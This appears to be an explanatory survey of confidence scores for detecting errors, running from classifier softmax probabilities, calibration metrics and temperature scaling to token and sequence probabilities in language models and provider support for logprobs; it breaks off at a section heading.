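# Classifier Confidence and Token Probabilities: Detecting Errors in Generated Answers

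## How a classifier's confidence is used to catch errors

Error detection, in machine learning, means telling a model's right outputs from its wrong ones before anyone has checked them. This is usually done with a confidence score, a number that should be higher when an output is more likely to be right. An uncertainty score is the negative of this score. Researchers developed most of the theory and measures of success on classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list, such as the digit in a scanned image or the subject of a news story. A classifier gives one probability for the label it chooses, whereas a language model writes an answer piece by piece and gives a probability for every piece, so its answer has no single obvious confidence. The methods for language models grew out of those for classifiers and use many of the same terms.

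### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a neural classifier computes one number for each label, called a logit. Logits can be negative or large, and they add up to nothing in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. For labels with logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of label k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

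Suppose a classifier of animal photographs computes logits of 3 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "fox". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier picks "cat", the label with the highest probability. That probability, 0.84, is called the maximum softmax probability.

That number can be read as confidence because of how classifiers are usually trained. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) recalls the standard result that this loss is lowest, on average, only when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. If a perfectly trained classifier gave "cat" a probability of 0.84 on many pictures, 84% of them would show cats. Real networks fall short of this. Softmax also makes the probabilities sum to one over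 the listed labels, so a classifier shown a teapot must still divide all the probability among cat, dog and fox. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, notes that this competition between labels can inflate confidence on inputs unlike anything in the training data.

### Answering, abstaining and deferring

C. K. Chow worked out how to use such a probability in a 1957 paper on character recognition, and returned to the subject in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and declining to answer has a loss of c. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected loss of 1 − p, which is less than c when p is greater than 1 − c. Chow's rule is to answer when p is above this threshold and abstain when it is below. With c = 0.2, the classifier answers only when p is above 0.8. As *Classification with Rejection Based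 on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the decision is the same whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so applying the rule doesn't require exact probabilities, only which side of the threshold each input falls on.

Abstaining usually means passing the input to someone or something else. A hospital might send uncertain scans to a radiologist. In a model cascade, a small model handles every input first and defers those where its confidence is low to a larger model. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, describe Chow's rule as the standard way to decide when to defer if both models are classifiers, and as very hard to improve on in most natural settings. The rule doesn't account for whether the larger model would do any better. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, built a cascade that does. They grouped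 held-out examples by the small model's confidence, measured how much more confident the large model was in each group, and kept the small model's answer wherever the large model's advantage was slight.

Chow assumed that the true probabilities are known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) observes that they are usually unknown in real problems, and cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule performed badly when the estimates were far from the true values. The effect of an estimation error depends on the kind of error.

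### Ranking and calibration

Suppose five answers have confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60, and are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, respectively. These confidences can be judged on ranking, which is whether right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, and on calibration, which is whether the confidences match how often the answers are right. Guo and colleagues illustrate calibration with 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

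The common measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The example has three right answers and two wrong ones, which makes six pairs. The right answers at 0.95 and 0.90 score higher than both wrong ones. The right answer at 0.70 scores higher than the wrong one at 0.60 but lower than the one at 0.85. Five of the six pairs are in the correct order, so AUROC is about 0.83.

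Calibration looks worse. Mean confidence is 0.80 while accuracy is 0.60, so the scores are too high by 0.20 on average. Halving every score lowers mean confidence to 0.40, which makes the scores too low by 0.20 on average. All six pairs keep their order, so AUROC is still 5/6.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses calibration into one number. It sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

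ECE = Σ (size of group / number of answers) × |accuracy of group − mean confidence of group|.

If the top three answers in the example form one group and the bottom two form another, the gaps are 0.23 and 0.15, and ECE is 0.20. Halving the scores also happens to give an ECE of 0.20, because ECE ignores the sign of each gap and so cannot distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Multiplying the original scores by 0.75 instead lowers ECE to 0.01 and again leaves AUROC unchanged.

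A third measure, the prediction rejection ratio or PRR, is closer to how people use confidence in practice. Remove the lowest-scored answers one at a time and record the accuracy of those that remain. In the example it runs 0.60, 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1, which averages 0.803. Removing answers at random would leave accuracy at 0.60 on average. A perfect ordering would remove both wrong answers first and average 0.87. PRR is the share of the possible improvement that the score achieves:

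PRR = (0.803 − 0.60) / (0.87 − 0.60) ≈ 0.75.

PRR is 0 for random rejection and 1 for perfect rejection. Like AUROC, it depends only on the order of the scores. All three measures also require reliable judgments of which answers are right, and these are harder to get for generated text than for labels.

The five answers also show when calibration and ranking matter. A threshold derived from costs needs calibrated scores. With an abstention cost of 0.2, Chow's rule applied to the raw scores accepts the top three answers, one of which is wrong, for a total cost of 1.4. Applied to the scores multiplied by 0.75, it abstains on all five, for a total of 1.0. A threshold tuned on labelled examples doesn't need calibrated scores, and what it can achieve depends only on how well the scores rank the answers. Here, tuning would put the threshold between 0.85 and 0.90 on the raw scale, which accepts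 only the top two answers and lowers the total cost to 0.6.

### The 2016 baseline

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made the maximum softmax probability the standard point of comparison. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained ordinary classifiers on images and text, split each test set into examples the classifier got right and wrong, and measured how well the top probability separated the two groups. They used AUROC instead of plain accuracy because errors are rare. The digit classifier was right more than 98% of the time, so a detector that approved every prediction would have been more than 98% accurate without catching any errors.

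| Task | Error rate | AUROC | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 subjects | 7.3% | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Parts of speech, newspaper text | 3.7% | 0.96 | 0.71 |
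| Parts of speech, tweets | 12.6% | 0.89 | 0.69 |

The ranking is good throughout, though on the image tasks it weakens as the classifier's error rate rises. The last column shows that when the digit classifier was wrong, it still gave its chosen digit an average probability of 0.86. On random noise, the average was 0.91. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that softmax probabilities "should not be viewed as a direct representation of confidence". They attributed this partly to the exponential in the softmax formula, because a small addition to one logit can change the probabilities a great deal. The probabilities were still useful for ranking. They distinguished the noise images from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits mostly scored even higher.

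### Temperature scaling

To find the source of the excess confidence, Guo and colleagues compared a small 5-layer network of an older design with a 110-layer network on the 100-class photographs. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. They attribute this to the training loss. Once a large network labels nearly every training example correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident, so continued training raises its confidence. During one stretch of training, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on the same test data rose, because the network's probabilities got worse even as it chose the correct label more often.

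"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" recommends temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a temperature below 1 sharpens them. In the animal example, T = 2 lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.84 to 0.63, and T = 0.5 raises it to 0.98. Scaling never changes which label is most probable, so it doesn't affect accuracy. Engineers fit T on labelled examples held out from training, choosing the value that gives the correct labels the highest overall probability.

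Temperature scaling can greatly reduce ECE with only one parameter. Hao and colleagues used it to reduce ECE on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 0.262 to 0.030, measured on examples they had not used to fit the temperature. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that moderate content, found every general-purpose model overconfident, with best temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0, and a single temperature cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Temperature scaling can also correct underconfidence. Two classifiers of brain scans in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) were slightly underconfident, and a temperature of about 0.62 reduced their ECE from around 0.07 to 0.02. Not all newer designs share the overconfidence of 2017 models. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites a finding by Minderer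 and colleagues that vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, are better calibrated than the older convolutional networks. The direction and size of the calibration error therefore have to be measured for each model.

Whether temperature scaling also helps to catch errors depends partly on whether it changes how inputs rank by confidence. *Safety-Flag* treats the ranking as unchanged. This is correct with two labels, because the top probability depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing every gap by the same number preserves their order. With three or more labels, the order can change, as *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) explains. A higher temperature gives more weight to many weak rivals relative to one strong one. For example, an input with logits 2, 0 and −10 has a top probability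 of 0.88 at T = 1, below the 0.91 of an input with logits 2, −1 and −1. At T = 2, the first input ranks higher, with 0.73 against 0.69.

The effect is small in practice. When Rabanser and Papernot tested three networks on the 100-class photographs, temperature scaling clearly improved ECE but left the classifier about as far from a perfect ordering as before. They also warn against some other calibration methods, such as histogram binning, which replaces each score with the average for its group. This improves calibration but erases the order within the group.

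### Attempts to improve on the baseline

A different score might improve the ranking when rescaling does not, but tests of the dozens proposed since 2016 have mostly been unfavorable. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared scores from four research communities on six image datasets, including versions with blurred or noisy images and with unfamiliar subtypes of known classes. None beat the softmax baseline across the realistic range of failures. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) likewise found that no advanced score was consistently better than the baseline across medical image datasets.

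Jaeger and colleagues argue that part of the trouble is that many methods were built to detect outliers, meaning inputs unlike the training data, rather than wrong predictions. A classifier that separates apes from bears may correctly label a species of ape that was missing from its training set. An outlier detector would be right to flag the picture as unfamiliar, but treating that flag as a sign of a classification error would be a false alarm. In their tests, the outlier methods did best on images from entirely foreign categories, while softmax confidence did better on subtler changes.

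They also found that some earlier comparisons had probably underestimated the baseline. Computers store probabilities with limited precision, and a very confident network produces many values that round to exactly 1. Those predictions tie, so they can no longer be ranked by confidence. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, AUROC was 0.95 with 64-bit numbers, 0.86 with the usual 32 bits and 0.69 with 16 bits. Computing the softmax at higher precision, or applying a temperature first, avoids most of the loss.

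In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) found that the maximum softmax probability caught errors better than a consistency score, which treats a prediction as more reliable if it stays the same when the image is rotated slightly or given a little noise. The consistency score needs seven runs of the network per image and took 8 to 15 times as long as the softmax score. For networks that kept their pretrained features and learned only a final layer, the maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 0.876, with or without temperature scaling, against 0.819 for the consistency score. The figures were 0.891 against 0.855 for transformers, and 0.920 against 0.904 for networks trained fully on the task.

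Kalita and Singh also explain why the consistency score adds little. A small change to an image flips the label only if it moves the logits enough to close the gap between the top label and the runner-up. In their data, such changes moved the logits of correctly and incorrectly labelled images by about the same amount, so whether a prediction flipped depended mostly on the size of the initial gap. The maximum softmax probability already reflects that gap, and the consistency score is only a noisier measure of it. Averaging the probabilities over several altered copies of the image did help, raising AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939 on the fully trained networks. Rabanser and Papernot got their largest improvement in ordering in a similar way, by averaging five networks trained from different starting points. Both methods improve the estimate of the probability itself.

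The baseline score, maximum softmax probability, is weak at catching errors made with high confidence. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, attribute this to the score compressing everything the network has computed about an image, 768 numbers in one of their models, into a single value. They added a second signal, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of correctly classified training images with the same label. On altered and unusual versions of ImageNet, the baseline alone had an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.85 for the three networks they report in detail. Adding the new signal raised this by 0.001 to 0.009. Of the 18 other existing scores in the comparison, only one beat the baseline on any of those networks, by 0.0002. The combined score still misses errors on images that look thoroughly typical of the wrong class.

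The consistency score helps more when something has corrupted the confidence itself. Kalita and Singh tested their classifiers on images deliberately altered to cause errors. Even at the mildest setting, the maximum softmax probability separated clean images from attacked ones with an AUROC of only 0.37, worse than guessing, because the attacked images tended to score higher. The consistency score reached 0.83. It also beat softmax-based confidence on images with heavy random noise, but a detector that combined both kinds of score and was trained only on clean images improved by just 0.009 on noisy ones.

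We should not expect any score to reach an AUROC of 1, because some inputs are ambiguous and even the best possible classifier will get some of them wrong with no sign of the error. Kalita and Singh's results for the same networks ranged from 0.95 on a set of easy photographs to 0.78 on retinal scans, where the classifiers were right only about 63% of the time. Still, the top probability requires no extra computation and is very hard to beat when the data is like the classifier's training data.

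### Tokens and decoding

At each step, a language model is a classifier whose labels are the tokens in its vocabulary, a very long list of words and parts of words. Its input is the prompt and whatever it has already written. The model computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into the next-token distribution, which gives each token's probability of coming next. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

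The method of picking each token is called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so repeated runs can give different answers. Common variants restrict the draw to the most probable tokens. Many systems also divide the logits by a temperature before sampling. This is the same arithmetic as temperature scaling, which changes only the reported confidence in a classifier, but in sampling it changes what the model writes.

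According to Gupta and colleagues, the difference that matters for error detection is that a language model produces a distribution for every token it writes, while a classifier produces only one per input. The number of tokens also varies from answer to answer. A forty-token answer has forty maximum softmax probabilities, most of them for words that don't affect whether the answer is correct.

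## What a token probability is a probability of

### The chain rule

The chain rule of probability turns a model's next-token probabilities, or token probabilities for short, into the probability of a whole response. For a prompt x and a response made of tokens y₁ to y_n,

p(y₁ … y_n | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_n | x, y₁ … y_{n−1}).

The product of the probabilities of a response's tokens is called the sequence probability. It is exact and doesn't assume that the tokens are independent, because each token's probability is conditional on the tokens before it. The last token is normally a marker that ends the response, and including it makes the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one.

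Suppose a model has to name the author of *Frankenstein*. It gives "Mary" a probability of 0.7, then "Shelley" 0.98, then the end marker 0.9. The sequence probability of "Mary Shelley" is 0.7 × 0.98 × 0.9, or about 0.62. Software adds the logarithms of the probabilities, called logprobs, instead of multiplying, because the product of several hundred probabilities can be too small for a computer to store.

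Gupta and colleagues treat the sequence probability as the natural starting point for extending Chow's rule to language models. Unlike a classifier, a language model has far too many possible responses to list, and greedy decoding can miss the most probable one. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding starts with A and writes a response with probability 0.30, although one starting with B has probability 0.36.

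### The argument from classification

The case for using the sequence probability as a confidence score is that every possible response is a class, and the model gives each class a probability. The probability of the response it writes is then a classifier's confidence, and whatever works for classifiers should work here.

The argument needs four premises: the candidates exclude one another, exactly one of them is right, scores are comparable from one input to the next, and training pushes each candidate's score towards how often it is right. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the first three hold almost by construction and the last holds roughly. All four are less safe to assume for generated text.

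The strings a model can write are mutually exclusive, but several of them can express the same answer, and a grader marks the meaning. If a model gives 0.50 to "Paris", 0.30 to "It's Paris" and 0.15 to "The capital of France is Paris", the sequence probability of the answer it writes is at most 0.50, even though 95% of its probability is on the same city. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) discusses this problem under the name surface-form competition. A fixed list of options doesn't remove it because, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out, the probabilities of the listed options can add up to less than one, with the remainder on other text.

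The best reply is to redefine the classes. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, group strings by meaning and add up the probabilities within each group:

P(meaning k | x) = sum of p(y | x) over all responses y that mean k.

Meanings defined this way exclude one another, so the model becomes an ordinary classifier over them. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it. This sum has too many terms to compute, so Nakkiran and colleagues estimated it by sampling 50 responses to each question. Grouping strings by meaning works well for short factual answers, but the probability of a single string is then only a lower bound on the probability of its meaning. Wagner and Abend add that it is not always clear how to group responses. If the classes are heads and tails, "probably heads" is hard to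 place, and a long response may describe several events at once.

A token can have a low probability because several candidates are correct. In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a LLaMA-2 model to name one president. The most probable first token of the name had a probability of only 0.377, and the next three had 0.202, 0.178 and 0.178. The candidates included Barack Obama and Abraham Lincoln, both correct answers. The four probabilities add up to 0.935, so the model was very likely to answer correctly. When they asked where the evolution of the universe will ultimately lead, which physicists have not settled, the top token had a probability of 0.828. A threshold between 0.377 and 0.828 would therefore flag the answer about the president and accept the one about the universe.

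Adding up the probabilities of all the right answers would solve this, but that requires already knowing which answers are right, and the score was meant to help determine that. Grouping answers by meaning doesn't help either, because Obama and Lincoln are different answers.

Ma, Chen and colleagues trace the problem to softmax, which keeps only the differences between logits. Logits of 20 and 18 give the same probabilities as logits of 30 and 28, namely 0.88 and 0.12. They argue that the lost level carries information, since a token's logit grows as the model meets more training examples that support it. Three answers seen once each and three answers seen a thousand times each would have the same probabilities but different logits. LogTokU therefore takes the K largest logits at a position, α₁ to α_K, and computes

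model uncertainty = K / ((α₁ + 1) + … + (α_K + 1)),

which is low when several candidates all have large logits. It multiplies this by a measure of how evenly the logits are spread, so a token counts as unreliable only if the spread is wide and the logits are small.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this score had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.80 for six LLaMA models. Scores based on token probabilities reached 0.61 to 0.68, and scores based on token entropy reached 0.64 to 0.73. The gain is substantial, but the explanation is less certain, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the training loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine the level of the logits. Ma, Chen and colleagues reply that the path taken during training does constrain it. They also graded the answers with an automatic text-similarity metric, which can mark a correct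 answer wrong because of its wording.

Sequence probabilities are not directly comparable between responses of different lengths, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one. Three tokens at 0.80 give 0.51, while twenty tokens at 0.95 give 0.36, even though each token in the longer response was more probable. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, note that the sequence probability penalises a longer response even when a shorter one means the same thing.

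Even so, comparing sequence probabilities across questions is often informative. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested models from the Qwen and OLMo families on six benchmarks, using eight decoding methods. Within a benchmark, responses with higher sequence probability were usually right more often. The relationship was strongest on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and weaker but mostly positive on tests of science, medicine, general knowledge and programming. On IFEval, which tests whether a response follows formatting instructions, it was often strongly negative for base models (those that have only been through pretraining). These correlations use averages over ten groups of responses, which removes most of the scatter, so a near-perfect correlation doesn't mean that the score separates individual right and wrong answers nearly perfectly.

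Zenn and Geiping found that the relationship between probability and accuracy mostly disappears among several responses to the same prompt, where correlations were often weak, or as likely to be negative as positive. The length problem alone would suggest the opposite, since responses to one prompt should be the easiest to compare. A plausible explanation is that sequence probability largely reflects how hard the question is for the model. That helps with deciding which questions to send to a person, but not much with choosing among several answers to the same question. Decoding settings that produced more probable responses didn't reliably produce more accurate ones either.

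### What training aims at

Pretraining a language model uses the same loss as training a classifier, but the label is the next token in a text that somebody wrote. A perfect model's probabilities would therefore match how often people write something, which can differ from how often it is true. Wagner and Abend cite a finding by Paik and colleagues that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

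Their main example is a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time, and a model has to say how the next toss will land. A model that imitates text should write "heads" as often as people do in that context, which may be more than 70% of the time. A model tuned to predict accurately should always write "heads", because that is the best guess on every toss, so its token probability should be 1. A user who wants to know the chance of heads needs the number 0.7. Different stages of training push towards different targets:

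- Pretraining fits the distribution of written text.
- Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, uses the same loss on example responses that people or other models have prepared, and so fits the distribution of those responses.
- Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score well. The reward judges one response at a time, so on its own it is highest when all the probability goes to the best-scoring response. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model.

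Wagner and Abend conclude that generation probabilities "should not be interpreted as confidence scores" in a model that answers questions. On their view, the many studies that report overconfidence make a category error, because nobody trained the generation probability to match the chance that the answer is correct. They would rather have the model state a probability as part of its answer. Their argument shows that theory doesn't guarantee calibration in such a model, but token probabilities could still be useful for finding errors, which requires only that right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones.

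Nakkiran and colleagues give the best defence of the premise, at least for base models. If a meaning is right only 60% of the time on questions where a model gives it 70% of its probability, the model could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from every string with that meaning. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They then assume that pretraining finds improvements that are easy to learn. This one is easy only if the model can predict, before its first token, how its answers will be distributed over meanings. That is plausible for a question about a capital city, but much less so for a problem that takes many steps to solve.

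More than 650 experiments tested the theory, using models of half a billion to about 70 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated over meanings, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones. Many models given further training were overconfident. The defence therefore holds for base models that answer directly, with confidence measured over meanings. It doesn't cover the probability of a single string, or the tuned models that most people use.

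### Tokens that follow a mistake

Even a perfectly calibrated token probability applies only to the next token. Suppose the model in the *Frankenstein* example samples "Percy" as its first token, with a probability of 0.2. The next token, "Shelley", may then have a probability of 0.99, which is reasonable because "Shelley" very often follows "Percy" in texts about English literature. This probability can be high even though the answer is wrong, because it measures how well "Shelley" fits the text so far, including the mistake.

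An error shows up in the probability of the token where the model chose between the right and wrong answers. If that token had a low probability, a score that uses it can catch the mistake. But if the model gave the wrong answer a high probability, every token in the answer will look reliable. The same problem occurs when a model reasons before it answers. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) note in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* that answer tokens can be highly likely after a wrong line of reasoning.

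### How post-training changes the numbers

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, including SFT and reinforcement learning. Its effect on calibration became widely known through OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which showed that the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated and that post-training made them less so. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the effect in six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and read confidence from the probabilities of the letters A to D. They ran each tuned model with and without its chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns, to separate the effect of training from that of the format. The table gives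 ECE (lower is better).

| Model | Base | Tuned, no chat template | Tuned, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning raised ECE by 0.13 on average, and the chat template added another 0.03. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 percentage points with tuning and another 1.1 with the template. The total increase in ECE ranged from 0.05 for the larger Llama to 0.36 for the smaller Gemma, so one tuned model's calibration is weak evidence about another's.

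Part of the template's effect seems to come from who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question with an answer and measured P(True), the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether the answer is right. P(True) was 0.16 higher on average when the answer appeared in the model's own turn than when the same answer appeared in the user's turn.

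Studies that separate the stages of post-training mostly link worse calibration to preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base version of Mistral 7B and a version with only SFT were better calibrated than one that had also undergone direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured confident errors in the Tülu 3 models, whose developers published a checkpoint after each stage. These errors made up 1.16% of results after SFT, 2.79% after DPO and 3.83% after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The final figure was 13.7 times that of the base model. Confident errors would become more common even if training raised confidence equally in right and wrong answers, so the increase is better evidence that the probabilities became sharper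 than that they became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

SFT can also harm calibration. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found overconfidence on MMLU after instruction tuning, whichever dataset the developers had used. SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so the likely cause is the change of data. A model can fit its tuning examples well and still be miscalibrated on other questions. Label smoothing, which trains the model to assign slightly less than full probability to each correct token, reduced the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy.

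According to *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), reinforcement learning is also limited because it can only reinforce responses that the model already produces. The researchers sampled responses from the models before this training and found none with a moderate, well-calibrated probability on the token that states the decision, so there was nothing suitable to reward. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did but left the models overconfident.

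Developers can make calibration part of the objective. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used the model's own token-level confidence as the reward and improved calibration on arithmetic and multiple-choice tests without reducing accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that standard benchmarks give developers little reason to do this, because most score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy.

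Post-training may do less damage to the ranking of answers by probability, which matters most for error detection, than to calibration. Zenn and Geiping found that higher sequence probability went with correctness more consistently in post-trained models than in base models. On IFEval, the correlation was often strongly negative in base models and slightly positive in post-trained ones. If the ranking survives, a recalibration step such as temperature scaling can correct much of the miscalibration. However, probabilities can saturate. When nearly every answer has a probability above 0.99, the ranking depends on small differences that rounding can erase, as it did for very confident image classifiers.

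### What the logged number depends on

The same model can write the same response and leave different numbers in the log, because decoding settings change the distribution from which the system draws each token. As Zenn and Geiping set out, sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales those. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability passes a chosen level, and rescales in the same way. For three possible tokens, the effect is:

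| Setting | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Top-k with k = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Some software logs the probabilities before these steps, and some logs them afterwards. The difference compounds over a response. Ten tokens like A have a sequence probability of 0.006 in the unmodified distribution and 0.08 at temperature 0.5. Greedy decoding keeps only the top token, so software that logs the modified distribution records a probability of 1 for every token, which makes the score useless. Raising the final product to a power doesn't undo the temperature, because the rescaling differs at every position. Changing the temperature can therefore change which of two responses scores higher. For a confidence score, the safest choice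 is to log the unmodified probabilities and record the settings with them.

A log may also contain only part of the distribution, because providers that return probabilities usually give them only for the chosen token and a few alternatives. For example, a request shown in the OpenAI forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* returns the top 20 for GPT-4.1 nano. The sequence probability can be calculated from the chosen tokens' probabilities alone, but token entropy requires the whole vocabulary. Calculating entropy from 20 tokens gives an approximation, which is good when those tokens hold nearly all the probability.

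### Which providers return probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read every logit. Commercial models offer less consistent access, and it has become worse for reasoning models, which write out a long line of thought before they answer. OpenAI's API reference page, *Create chat completion*, says that the available parameters differ between models, "particularly for newer reasoning models". Users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quote an error message for the GPT-5 series stating that "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

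Turning reasoning off can restore access to logprobs. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread from January 2026, a developer who wanted confidence scores for classification labels got logprobs from GPT-5.1 by setting its reasoning effort to "none". The list came back empty once the developer also required the output to follow a fixed data format, a common way to collect labels. According to OpenAI's *model guidance* for GPT-6, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept the "none" setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. If OpenAI still ties logprobs to that setting, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot return them.

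Google has followed a similar course. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced the July 2025 introduction of logprobs for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform, covering the chosen token and its top alternatives. In 2026, a developer's post, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* (J_Kvt, 2026), reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash returned no logprobs, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. Another developer's post, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API*, reported that Google's newer Interactions interface had no fields for requesting them. These user reports may describe temporary faults, so it is worth sending a test request to the exact model and interface before building a system on token probabilities. Where a provider returns none, repeated sampling can still estimate how often the model gives each answer, though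 this takes several responses per question.

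## Language models used as classifiers

A language model comes closest to an ordinary classifier when its whole answer is one token from a short list. The probability of that token can then be used as the confidence, and the length of the answer doesn't affect it. Developers use language models this way to score multiple-choice tests, sort documents and flag unsafe messages.

### Reading off the label probabilities

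Suppose a prompt asks which planet is the largest, offers A (Mars), B (Jupiter), C (Venus) and D (Earth), and ends with an instruction to reply with one letter. The four letters are the label tokens. The model processes the prompt once and computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Software then applies softmax to the four letters alone, as Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) do for questions about images in *Instinct vs. Reflection*:

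p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_D)).

The formula gives the same result whether z is a logit or a log-probability. It is equivalent to renormalising, which means dividing each letter's probability by the total for all four. The letter with the highest renormalised probability is the model's answer, and that probability takes the place of the maximum softmax probability.

The table shows the result for two versions of the prompt.

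| Next token | Version 1, raw | Version 1, renormalised | Version 2, raw | Version 2, renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | 0.225 | 0.009 | 0.225 |
| B | 0.54 | 0.675 | 0.027 | 0.675 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.075 | 0.003 | 0.075 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| Anything else | 0.20 | – | 0.96 | – |

Both versions give B a confidence of 0.675, which is the probability that the model writes B, given that it writes one of the four letters. In version 2, the probability that it writes any of those letters is only 0.04. The other 0.96 might belong to the start of a sentence such as "The largest planet is", to a refusal, or to a remark that none of the options is right. Renormalising hides this, but logging the total probability of the label tokens next to the score reveals it and takes almost no extra work.

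A commercial interface that returns only the 20 most probable tokens is usually enough to read the probabilities of a model's answer labels. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of whether models can pick the moral of a fable, found that GPT-4o's answer labels were consistently among those 20.

### When the first token is not the answer

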